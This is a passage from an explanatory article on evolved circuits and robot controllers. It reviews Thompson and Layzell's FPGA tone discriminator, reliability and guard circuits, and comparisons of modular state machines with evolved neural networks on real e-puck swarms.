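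They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit on that basis. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with several feedback loops. Some gates can block a loop. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0. When the tone goes high, a chain of such gates blocks every loop in A and B within 20 nanoseconds. The loop in C, which supplies the output, could in principle have kept a signal circulating, but measurements showed that it was steady too.

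The circuit's output changed only when the input fell from high to low. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit also responded correctly to a single high pulse, though it had not been evolved to do so. A pulse lasts 500 microseconds in the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in the 10 kHz tone. The output settled at the right level for the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ended. Yet the circuit seemed to be inactive for more than 99.9% of the pulse, so it was hard to see how it could have measured the pulse's length.

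They checked the inactivity in several ways:

- Power consumption dropped to its idle level during the pulse.
- They observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was working, and none changed during the pulse.
- A detector built from two spare cells, designed to catch signals too brief to see from outside, caught nothing in any loop.

They also simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, then rebuilt it from separate small chips. Neither version could tell the pulses apart. This is weaker evidence than the direct measurements, because a copy can fail for many reasons. But the simulated circuit also stopped changing within a few tens of nanoseconds, so the logic diagram was probably right about that, and something outside the diagram was storing the length of the pulse.

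The circuit's ancestry supported the same conclusion. Thompson and Layzell examined the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not have mattered, such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

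The final circuit works in a similar way. When a pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate, and its first 100 nanoseconds of activity depend on the pulse length. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output. This stage works in simulation and depends on precise delays in the signals leaving A. The unconnected cells all lie beside or on the paths of those signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as holding those cells fixed. This partly explained the cells' influence, though the exact physical coupling was still unknown.

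Thompson and Layzell could not find the physical quantity that is different after a long pulse than after a short one. They ruled out hidden signals and self-heating, among other candidates. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

### Will it still work in a year?

Thompson and Layzell argued that an evolved system may not divide into parts with separate jobs, so an engineer may not be able to understand it in the way many people expect, by knowing what each part does. They argued that the engineer should then ask narrower questions, such as whether a circuit will keep working for years when no trial lasted more than five seconds.

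A circuit can go wrong over time because its surroundings or components change, for instance through heat or ageing. It can also go wrong with no outside change at all, because some systems behave normally for a long time and then abruptly do something else. A standard example from the theory of dynamical systems is a quantity x that changes on every cycle according to

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + xₙ² + ε

where ε is a very small positive number. If x starts slightly below zero, it creeps upwards, takes about π/√ε cycles to get past zero, and then shoots away. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰ that takes about 314,000 cycles, or just over five minutes if a cycle lasts a millisecond. For more than 99% of that time x is within 0.001 of zero, so an observer would think it had settled.

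Suppose a circuit contained such a quantity and returned to its starting state after each burst. A five-second trial at a random moment would have less than a 2% chance of including a burst. A trial that always began just after a reset, as Thompson's did, would never include one. Selection would not favour a circuit that never fails over this one, even if the same short trial were repeated many times.

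Longer tests would help, but they soon become impractical. If failures happen at random at a constant average rate, it takes about three years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a year. A test that long can't be repeated for each of 250,000 evaluations in an evolutionary run.

Thompson and Layzell concluded, largely from the logic diagram, that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely, even though they didn't know how the circuit stored the length of a pulse. The circuit's loops return to a fixed state every time the tone goes high, which happens a thousand times a second for the lower tone and ten thousand times a second for the higher one. Each pulse erases any error in the loops of A and B, so errors there can't build up over hours.

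That conclusion is reasonable, but the unexplained part of the mechanism leaves a gap in it. The resets apply to the logic gates, while the unknown quantity changes during the pulse, when the gates are still. If that quantity were a charge that also built up slowly from one pulse to the next, the resets might not remove it. This is less likely because the circuit recognised a pulse even when the input had been low for only 200 nanoseconds beforehand, so the unknown quantity seems to depend mainly on the latest pulse. That observation doesn't rule out a slow drift over months.

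The argument also holds only while the tone keeps arriving, because nothing would reset the loops if the input stayed low for an hour. It doesn't cover ageing or temperature, to which the circuit was clearly sensitive.

For robot controllers with feedback loops, the same narrow question is whether anything regularly returns the network to a known state. In the touch-only arena robot, certain wall contacts reset unit 12, so an error in that unit would probably not outlast the next such contact. A robot circling on open floor without touching anything gets no such reset, so the answer depends on where the robot goes as well as on its wiring.

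### A simple guard around a part nobody understands

Thompson and Layzell also suggested placing a complex circuit inside a simpler system that detects failures and recovers from them. The simpler system could return the circuit to a safe starting state. Engineers might be able to prove that this system works, and the proof would not have to cover the evolved circuit.

Suppose a small hand-designed guard circuit sits between an evolved network and a robot's motors. If a bumper stays pressed for two seconds, the guard cuts the power, backs the robot away and restarts the network. The guard has only a timer and a few states, so a person can check all of them. If the bumper, the guard and the motor switch all work, the robot will not push against a wall for more than two seconds, whatever the network does.

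However, the guard can only detect failures that somebody has described. A robot that circles far from its target without touching anything would never trigger it. With the tone circuit, a guard could detect an output that flickers faster than the tones could be changing, but a steady wrong answer looks the same as a steady right one. To detect the wrong answer, the guard would need its own way to tell the tones apart, and then the evolved circuit might be unnecessary.

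The value of a guard depends on how the component tends to fail. If a controller fails once every 1,000 hours and the guard catches 95% of failures, an uncaught failure happens about once every 20,000 hours. But someone has to justify the 95%, and the failures nobody anticipated are the most likely to get through. Thompson and Layzell therefore saw partial analysis as a way to improve the guard, since engineers can design it to detect each failure mode that analysts discover.

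Restarting also helps only if the fault lies in the circuit's temporary state. If the chip is too cold, the restarted circuit will be wrong in the same way. NASA researchers have worked on a stronger form of recovery, which changes the circuit itself. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes redesigning circuits while they operate, for missions to places colder than −220°C or hotter than 470°C. In *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers*, a separate processor detects that a circuit has degraded and resets its switches to form a new one with the desired output. This processor must survive in the same harsh place without degrading much itself. It is also harder to verify than a timer, because it has to evaluate each new circuit, presumably from tests that are brief too.

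### Evolving on several chips at once

To address the fragility, Thompson planned in 1996 to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips would run in parallel, so the extra tests would not slow evolution down.

Thompson later built a version with five chips, which he described in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, he first listed what the circuit should tolerate, including variations in temperature, supply voltage, manufacture, output load and position on the chip. He then evolved the final population from the tone experiment further, with the five chips held at the limits of those conditions. Robust behaviour evolved in four out of five cases.

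This reduced the fragility considerably but did not remove it. If the five cases were independent runs, four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The five chips could also cover only a few combinations of conditions. Seven factors with two extremes each give 128 combinations, and a circuit that copes with heat and low voltage separately may fail when they occur together. Gordon and Bentley note that the circuits were not guaranteed to work in every condition within the limits.

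Varied trials don't always produce general solutions. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, testing candidates on only some of the possible inputs. Even when they drew a new random set of inputs in every generation, no fully correct multiplier evolved. A circuit that tolerates a range of temperatures may need only some slack in its timing, whereas a multiplier has to get every product right.

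In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) reported a further experiment, which produced a circuit that was also easier to analyse. They again scored circuits under varied conditions, but supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that evolution could use or ignore. The longer pulse lasts 3,000 ticks of this clock and the shorter one 300. The evolved circuit used the clock, and according to Gordon and Bentley, a digital simulation of it behaved exactly like the real chip. Analysts could therefore read every signal in the simulation without disturbing the circuit, which had been impossible with the 1996 design.

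A likely reason is that a circuit that has to work on several chips can't rely on the quirks of one, so selection favours mechanisms that ordinary logic can describe. But the clock may explain much of the result, because it gave evolution a reliable time reference that the earlier circuit lacked. The experiment changed both conditions, so it can't separate their effects.

A circuit evolved on a single modern chip can still depend on that particular chip and its temperature. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator without a clock on one modern FPGA and copied it to three others of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a very different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero.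 The output recovered once the chip cooled.

For comparison, Whitley and colleagues loaded a simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips. It ran on all of them, at frequencies that differed by at most about 6%. The chips were therefore quite similar, and the evolved circuit was fragile mostly because it depended so heavily on their small differences.

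## What is gained and lost by evolving controllers that people can read?

Thompson and Layzell tried to understand their circuit after it had evolved. Experimenters can avoid some of that work by evolving controllers only from parts whose roles a person can follow. Harvey and colleagues advised against such parts in 1992 because they expected the parts to restrict what evolution could find. If they were right, readable controllers should perform worse than unrestricted networks. In several later experiments on real robots, the readable controllers performed better, though probably not because people could read them.

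### State machines and behaviour trees

Much of the evidence comes from robot swarms, which are groups of robots that work together without central control. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method that builds a state machine for the robots in a swarm. People first write twelve modules for a particular type of robot. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, approach a light, move away from it, approach neighbouring robots, and move away from them. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours: black floor, grey floor, white floor, many neighbours, few neighbours, and a random draw. A search program then chooses up to four behaviours, gives each one up to four transitions to other behaviours, and adjusts the settings to get the highest score in simulation.

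Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, give an example with only two states:

- In the attraction state, the robot approaches its neighbours. If the floor is black, it switches to the stop state.
- In the stop state, the robot stands still. It switches back to attraction if the floor is grey, and otherwise with a probability of 25% at each step.

We can work out how a robot behaves on a black patch without running it. It stands still for four steps on average, moves for one and, if it is still on the patch, stops again. It is therefore still about 80% of the time. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so at the robot's top speed of 16 centimetres per second, each move covers at most 1.6 centimetres.

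We can't tell from the rules how many of twenty robots will gather on the patch. If most of them meet on grey floor first, their attraction to one another may keep them there. The module names can also be misleading, because every behaviour except stop includes obstacle avoidance. A robot in the attraction state may therefore turn away from a neighbour that gets too close.

A behaviour tree arranges the same kinds of parts into branches, and at each step the program works through them from the top of the tree. A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, while a selector node tries them in order until one succeeds. For example, a selector might first try the sequence "floor is black, stop" and, if that fails, go on to "approach neighbours". A reader can understand one branch without tracing where every transition leads. How long the robot spends in each branch still depends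 on what the robot encounters.

*Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees as a control architecture* describes Maple, a method that builds behavior trees from the same twelve modules. In many settings the trees did no better than state machines, so the choice between them may depend on which is easier to read.

### Five tasks for twenty robots

*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared these state machines with evolved networks and with controllers designed by human programmers. The networks came from a simple evolutionary method called EvoStick, which keeps the best 20 of 100 networks in each generation and fills the other 80 places with mutated copies. Each network connects 24 inputs directly to two wheels and has 50 adjustable numbers.

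Five colleagues, doctoral students with about two years' experience of swarm robotics, each devised a task without knowing what the modules were. Each then programmed the robots for two tasks that other people had devised. For one task they could write any code, and for the other they could only assemble controllers from the twelve modules. They had four hours per task. The automatic methods had 200,000 simulated runs per task, which took about two hours and twenty minutes on a computer cluster. Nobody could try a controller on real robots before the final test.

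In that test, a swarm of 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across, ran each controller ten times, for two minutes each time. With five tasks and four methods, there were 200 runs. Here is how the automatically designed state machines compared with the evolved networks.

| Task | Result on real robots |
|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | State machine significantly better |
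| Stay connected while covering the largest possible area | Evolved network better |
| Spread out while avoiding black areas | Differences of only a few centimetres |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | State machine significantly better; the network failed completely in four of ten runs |
| Gather on a black patch near a light | State machine significantly better |

Over all five tasks, the programmers who had to use the modules did best, followed by the automatically designed state machines. The evolved networks and the unrestricted programmers did significantly worse than both.

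The unrestricted programmers' poor result surprised everyone, including the programmers. They knew their own code and had watched it score well in the simulator, but it performed much worse on the real robots. A person can therefore understand a controller's rules and still fail to predict how well it will work. The two best methods both used the twelve modules, but the unrestricted programmers' code was presumably just as readable, at least to them.

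The experiment apparently tested only five controllers from each method, one per task. The programmers also always worked freely on the first day and with the modules on the second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

In 2015, Francesca and colleagues showed that a better search could improve the state machines without making them harder to read. The original program generated machines at random, tested them on one starting situation after another, and dropped those that performed significantly worse. Their new version, Chocolate, repeats this process and generates each new batch close to the survivors of the last, which makes it much more like evolution. In another 150 robot runs on the same five tasks, Chocolate significantly outperformed both the original program and the programmers who used the modules.

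These runs also included the earlier state machine for the shelter task, which had performed satisfactorily on the real robots in the first experiment. This time it did significantly worse on them than in simulation. In between, the robots, batteries and lights had worn, and the researchers had updated the robots' software and rebuilt the arena. A controller made of readable modules can evidently still depend on conditions that don't appear in its rules.

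### Nine ways to evolve a network

EvoStick is a basic method, so a more advanced one might have produced better networks. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested this by comparing EvoStick with eight versions of three more advanced algorithms. Two of them, CMA-ES and xNES, learn which combinations of changes tend to raise the score. The third, NEAT, evolves the network's wiring as well as its weights. For comparison, the researchers also included Chocolate and a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns for a random time.

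The swarm again consisted of 20 e-pucks, and the five tasks were gathering on one of two black patches, going to a home area, foraging, gathering in a shelter, and passing through a gate in the right direction. Every method designed ten controllers for each task, with 200,000 simulated runs per design. The comparison covered 450 evolved networks, so it is much stronger evidence about the methods than the 2014 experiment.

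In simulation, the networks performed about as well as Chocolate's state machines, and sometimes better. On the real robots, Chocolate performed somewhat worse than in simulation, but the networks dropped so far that they were only marginally better than the random walk. The small differences between the nine methods also disappeared. To combine the tasks, Hasselmann and colleagues put the scores on a scale where 0 was the worst result on real robots and 1 was the best. Many simulated scores were above 1, higher than any method achieved on the real robots.

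Videos of the runs show some of what went wrong. Simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while the real ones got stuck. Simulated robots also moved in orderly circles, but slight differences between the real robots' sensors and motors made some of their paths squashed and irregular. Both problems were worse where robots crowded together.

Three of the nine methods produced networks with no hidden units, in which each weight gives the direct effect of one input on one wheel. These networks are much easier to follow than the recurrent ones from Sussex, and are rather like Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles. They did about as badly on the robots as the more complicated networks, so we can't conclude that the networks failed because nobody could read them.

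### Why did the modules work better?

The researchers' explanation is that the networks overfitted the simulator, which means that they adapted to features of it that real robots don't share. In machine learning, one can split a model's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that comes from restricting the kinds of model available, and variance is the error that comes from fitting accidental features of the training data. A restricted model usually has more bias and less variance. For evolved controllers, the simulator plays the role of the training data. Suppose a network scores 95 points in simulation, 60 from behaviour that works anywhere and 35 from quirks of the simulator, while a more restricted state machine scores 80, of which only 5 come from quirks. On the robots, the points from quirks disappear, so the network scores 60 and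 the state machine scores 75.

A state machine has far fewer options than a neural network. Four states and sixteen exits, each with six possible modules, allow at most 6²⁰ combinations, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. If each of a network's 50 weights could take only ten values, there would be 10⁵⁰ networks. These counts are crude, because the modules also have adjustable settings and many different networks behave alike. IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory behind these experiments, calls the modules "coarser" building blocks, which may describe the difference better than the counts do.

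The search method is one of several other possible explanations, since the state machines and the networks came from different search programs. Francesca and colleagues checked this by using the state machines' search program to design networks for two tasks, aggregation and foraging. These networks never did better than EvoStick's, either in simulation or on robots, so the search method does not explain the networks' weaker performance.

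A state machine also has memory, because its current state depends on what happened earlier, while most of the evolved networks had none. But two of the NEAT versions could evolve feedback loops, which can provide memory, and they had the same trouble on real robots.

The simulator might have been bad. Hasselmann and colleagues argue that it wasn't, because the random walk behaved almost the same in simulation and reality. Their argument would be stronger if the random walk had tested crowded robots, where the simulator's errors were largest. Randomly moving robots have no tendency to crowd together, so the random walk shows only that the simulator was accurate for robots that were mostly spread out.

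The modules may have worked well because of the expertise that went into them, and this explanation is the hardest to exclude. People who knew the e-puck wrote them, and five of the six behaviours steer around obstacles. The evolved networks' most visible fault was that their robots got stuck on walls and on each other, so Chocolate may have done better because its designers had already dealt with that problem, rather than because it had fewer options. The result for human programmers doesn't show which explanation is right, because the modules gave them the same ready-made skills as well as restricting them.

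Ligot found support for the overfitting explanation in the pseudo-reality experiments, where evolved networks lost their lead in a second simulator, without real hardware. This suggests that any change of conditions can expose overfitting. But good obstacle avoidance would probably help in both simulators, so expertise could still explain part of the difference.

A more direct test would use modules that nobody wrote by hand. *AutoMoDe-Arlequin* (2020) describes evolving small networks as behaviours, without reference to any particular task, and then assembling them into state machines. Hasselmann's method, Nata, also generates the conditions for switching between behaviours automatically. If such controllers kept their performance on real robots as well as Chocolate's do, human expertise in the modules could not be the main reason Chocolate's controllers keep theirs. The Arlequin paper calls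 its preliminary results promising, but that doesn't tell us how much of the advantage remains.

These methods also make the controller harder to read. The diagram of states and transitions remains, but a state that was once labelled "approach the light" now contains a network that somebody has to analyse. In exchange, nobody has to write modules for each new type of robot. Hasselmann considers the expertise needed to write them a real disadvantage of the modular approach.

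Another useful test would be to restrict the networks without giving them modules, for example by stopping evolution before they adapt too closely to the simulator. According to Hasselmann and colleagues, earlier results suggest that this could help, but a reliable method would need more research. If it worked, it would support the overfitting explanation, because human expertise couldn't account for the improvement. For now, the experiments show that restricted choice and well-made modules are effective together, but not how much each contributes.

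### Networks that choose what to do

Some controllers are only partly readable. In these, a network selects from named behaviours instead of setting the speed of each wheel. An observer can see which behaviour is active, but not why the network selected it.

In *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors* (2012), Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen compared two sets of evolved neural networks on an e-puck robot in a maze two metres square. In the first corridor, the robot passes two flashing lights, and the side of each flash indicates which way to turn at one of the two junctions ahead. One set of networks drove the wheels directly, and the other chose between three hand-written behaviours: follow the wall, turn left and turn right. All the networks had ten hidden units with feedback loops, and each set came from 30 runs of evolution. The researchers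 tested the best five controllers from each set 16 times each on the real robot.

| Share of runs that reached the correct exit | Chooses behaviours | Drives wheels directly |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 controllers, in simulation | 87% | 42% |
| Best five, in simulation | 98% | 79% |
| Same five, on the real robot | 95% | 81% |

The readable behaviours made it easier to evolve controllers for the task. But the direct controllers did not, on average, perform worse on the real robot, although one dropped from 79% to 56% or 69% (the paper gives both figures). This differs sharply from the swarm experiments. One likely reason is that Duarte and colleagues based the simulated sensors on readings from two real robots, and a single robot in a maze has no neighbours to get stuck on. Evolved networks can therefore work well on real robots without prepared behaviours, at least when the simulator models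 the relevant conditions accurately.

The prepared behaviours limited how the robot could move. The hand-written turns rotated it by 90 degrees on the spot, while the direct controllers could cut corners and keep moving, so they sometimes finished faster. The networks that relied on prepared behaviours could not evolve this ability unless somebody added a suitable behaviour.

Some of the networks that chose behaviours moved through the maze without trouble but took the wrong exit. A record of their choices would show "turn left" where "turn right" was correct, but not whether the network had failed to detect a flash, failed to retain it or mixed up the order of the two flashes, because its memory of them is in the hidden units.

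### When the label is wrong

Godzik and colleagues also replaced wheel speeds with named actions, in what they called a symbolic controller. Their network selects forward, backward, left or right, and a second output sets the speed or angle. The first task was to drive fast and straight without hitting anything. In half the runs, the robot switched between forward and backward at top speed, earned a nearly perfect score and never came near a wall. It could do this because the simulated robot had no inertia.

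Networks that drove the motors directly evolved the same trick only when they had more than 20 hidden units and a wider range of weights. In this case the named actions made it easier for evolution to exploit the simulator, although the overfitting explanation implies that restricting a controller should make this harder. The named actions should also make the trick easier to spot, because it appears in the record as "forward, backward, forward, backward". Godzik and colleagues prevented the trick by rewarding only forward movement. The symbolic controllers then averaged 1,197, compared with 1,132 for direct controllers of about the same size, and their scores varied less.

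In a harder task, the robot had to explore an arena and return to a light to recharge before its battery ran out. As before, some networks drove the motors or chose actions. Others, called supervisors, chose among four behaviours that had evolved earlier: avoiding obstacles, following light, stopping, and sweeping the area. Godzik and colleagues ran each type ten times and then tested the best controllers in an arena three times as large.

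| What the network chooses | Average best score | Initial loss in the larger arena |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved behaviours built on named actions | 6,442 | About 12.5% |
| Motor speeds | 6,044 | A few per cent |
| Named actions | 5,902 | About 10% |
| Evolved behaviours built on motor speeds | 5,845 | More than 20% |

The type with the best score in training lost more in the larger arena than the direct controllers. Most direct controllers had stayed near the light, so the size of the arena hardly affected them. The supervisors explored, as the experimenters had wanted, but turned back too late when the distances grew. When recharging took twice as long, the supervisors that used named actions did best, because only they had learned to wait until the battery was full. Only controllers that had evolved with obstacles could reach the light when an obstacle stood in the way.

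How well each controller coped with new conditions depended on the strategy it had evolved and whether those conditions upset it, so these results don't support a general rule that readable controllers cope better. All of these tests took place in simulation, and Godzik and colleagues had only begun to try the obstacle avoiders on a real robot.

The best supervisor also shows how a behaviour's name can mislead. To reach the light, it used "stop" to turn until the robot faced the light and then "obstacle avoidance" to drive there, and it almost never used the light-following behaviour. The stopping behaviour had evolved under a score that penalised only movement of the robot's centre, so it made the robot spin rapidly on the spot. Light following was slower, and speed was important for this task. Someone who read only the names would think that the robot had stopped and then avoided something,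 when it was going to recharge.

Even so, the names made the strategy much easier to discover. Godzik and colleagues could count how often the supervisor used each behaviour and see that it hardly ever used light following. They also added as many as 20 useless or harmful behaviours, including one that drove straight into the nearest wall, and found that the evolved supervisors used almost none of them. Designers can therefore include many behaviours without knowing in advance which ones the supervisor will need.

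### Do modules make a network understandable?

A network can also become tidier without any prepared behaviours. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested a penalty on connections, much as the Sussex group had suggested. Their networks had to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a small artificial retina. When selection rewarded low connection costs as well as performance, the networks became significantly more modular than when it rewarded performance alone, and they adapted faster to new tasks.

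A modular network has groups of units with many connections inside each group and few between groups. A common measure, in its simplest form, is

Q = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²]

where L is the number of connections in the whole network, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the number of connection ends attached to units in that group. The squared term is roughly the share of connections that would fall inside the group by chance. If two groups have ten connections each and a single connection joins them, L is 21 and each dₛ is also 21. Q is then 2 × (10/21 − 1/4), or about 0.45. If all the units form one group, Q is zero.

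The formula counts connections and doesn't measure what a group does. A highly modular network may have one group for each side of the retina, which would help a reader a lot, or it may divide the work in a way that has no simple description. Even when a group has a clear job, how it does that job can be hard to follow, as with the nine units that made the touch-only robot circle.

People can instead divide the task themselves and evolve a separate network for each part. Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen, in *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, did this for a robot that had to leave a room, find a teammate in the maze with the flashing lights, and guide it back. Their controller has seven networks. Four drive the wheels, for jobs such as leaving the room or turning left, and the other three select which network is active.

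This made a difficult task manageable because Duarte and colleagues could score each part separately and reward a deciding network for choosing the right part at the right time. If they had scored the whole rescue, almost all random networks would have failed completely, leaving evolution little basis for selecting among them. The researchers could also test each part on a real robot before adding the next. The complete controller succeeded in more than 90% of its runs, both in simulation and on the real robot.

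The division also makes failures easier to locate. Only three of the ten runs for leaving the room produced a network that found the exit more than 90% of the time, and many of the others drove in circles or hit the walls. If one of those failed networks had gone into the final controller, an observer could have seen which of the seven networks was controlling the robot when it crashed. They would still have had to analyse that network to find out why, but not the other six.
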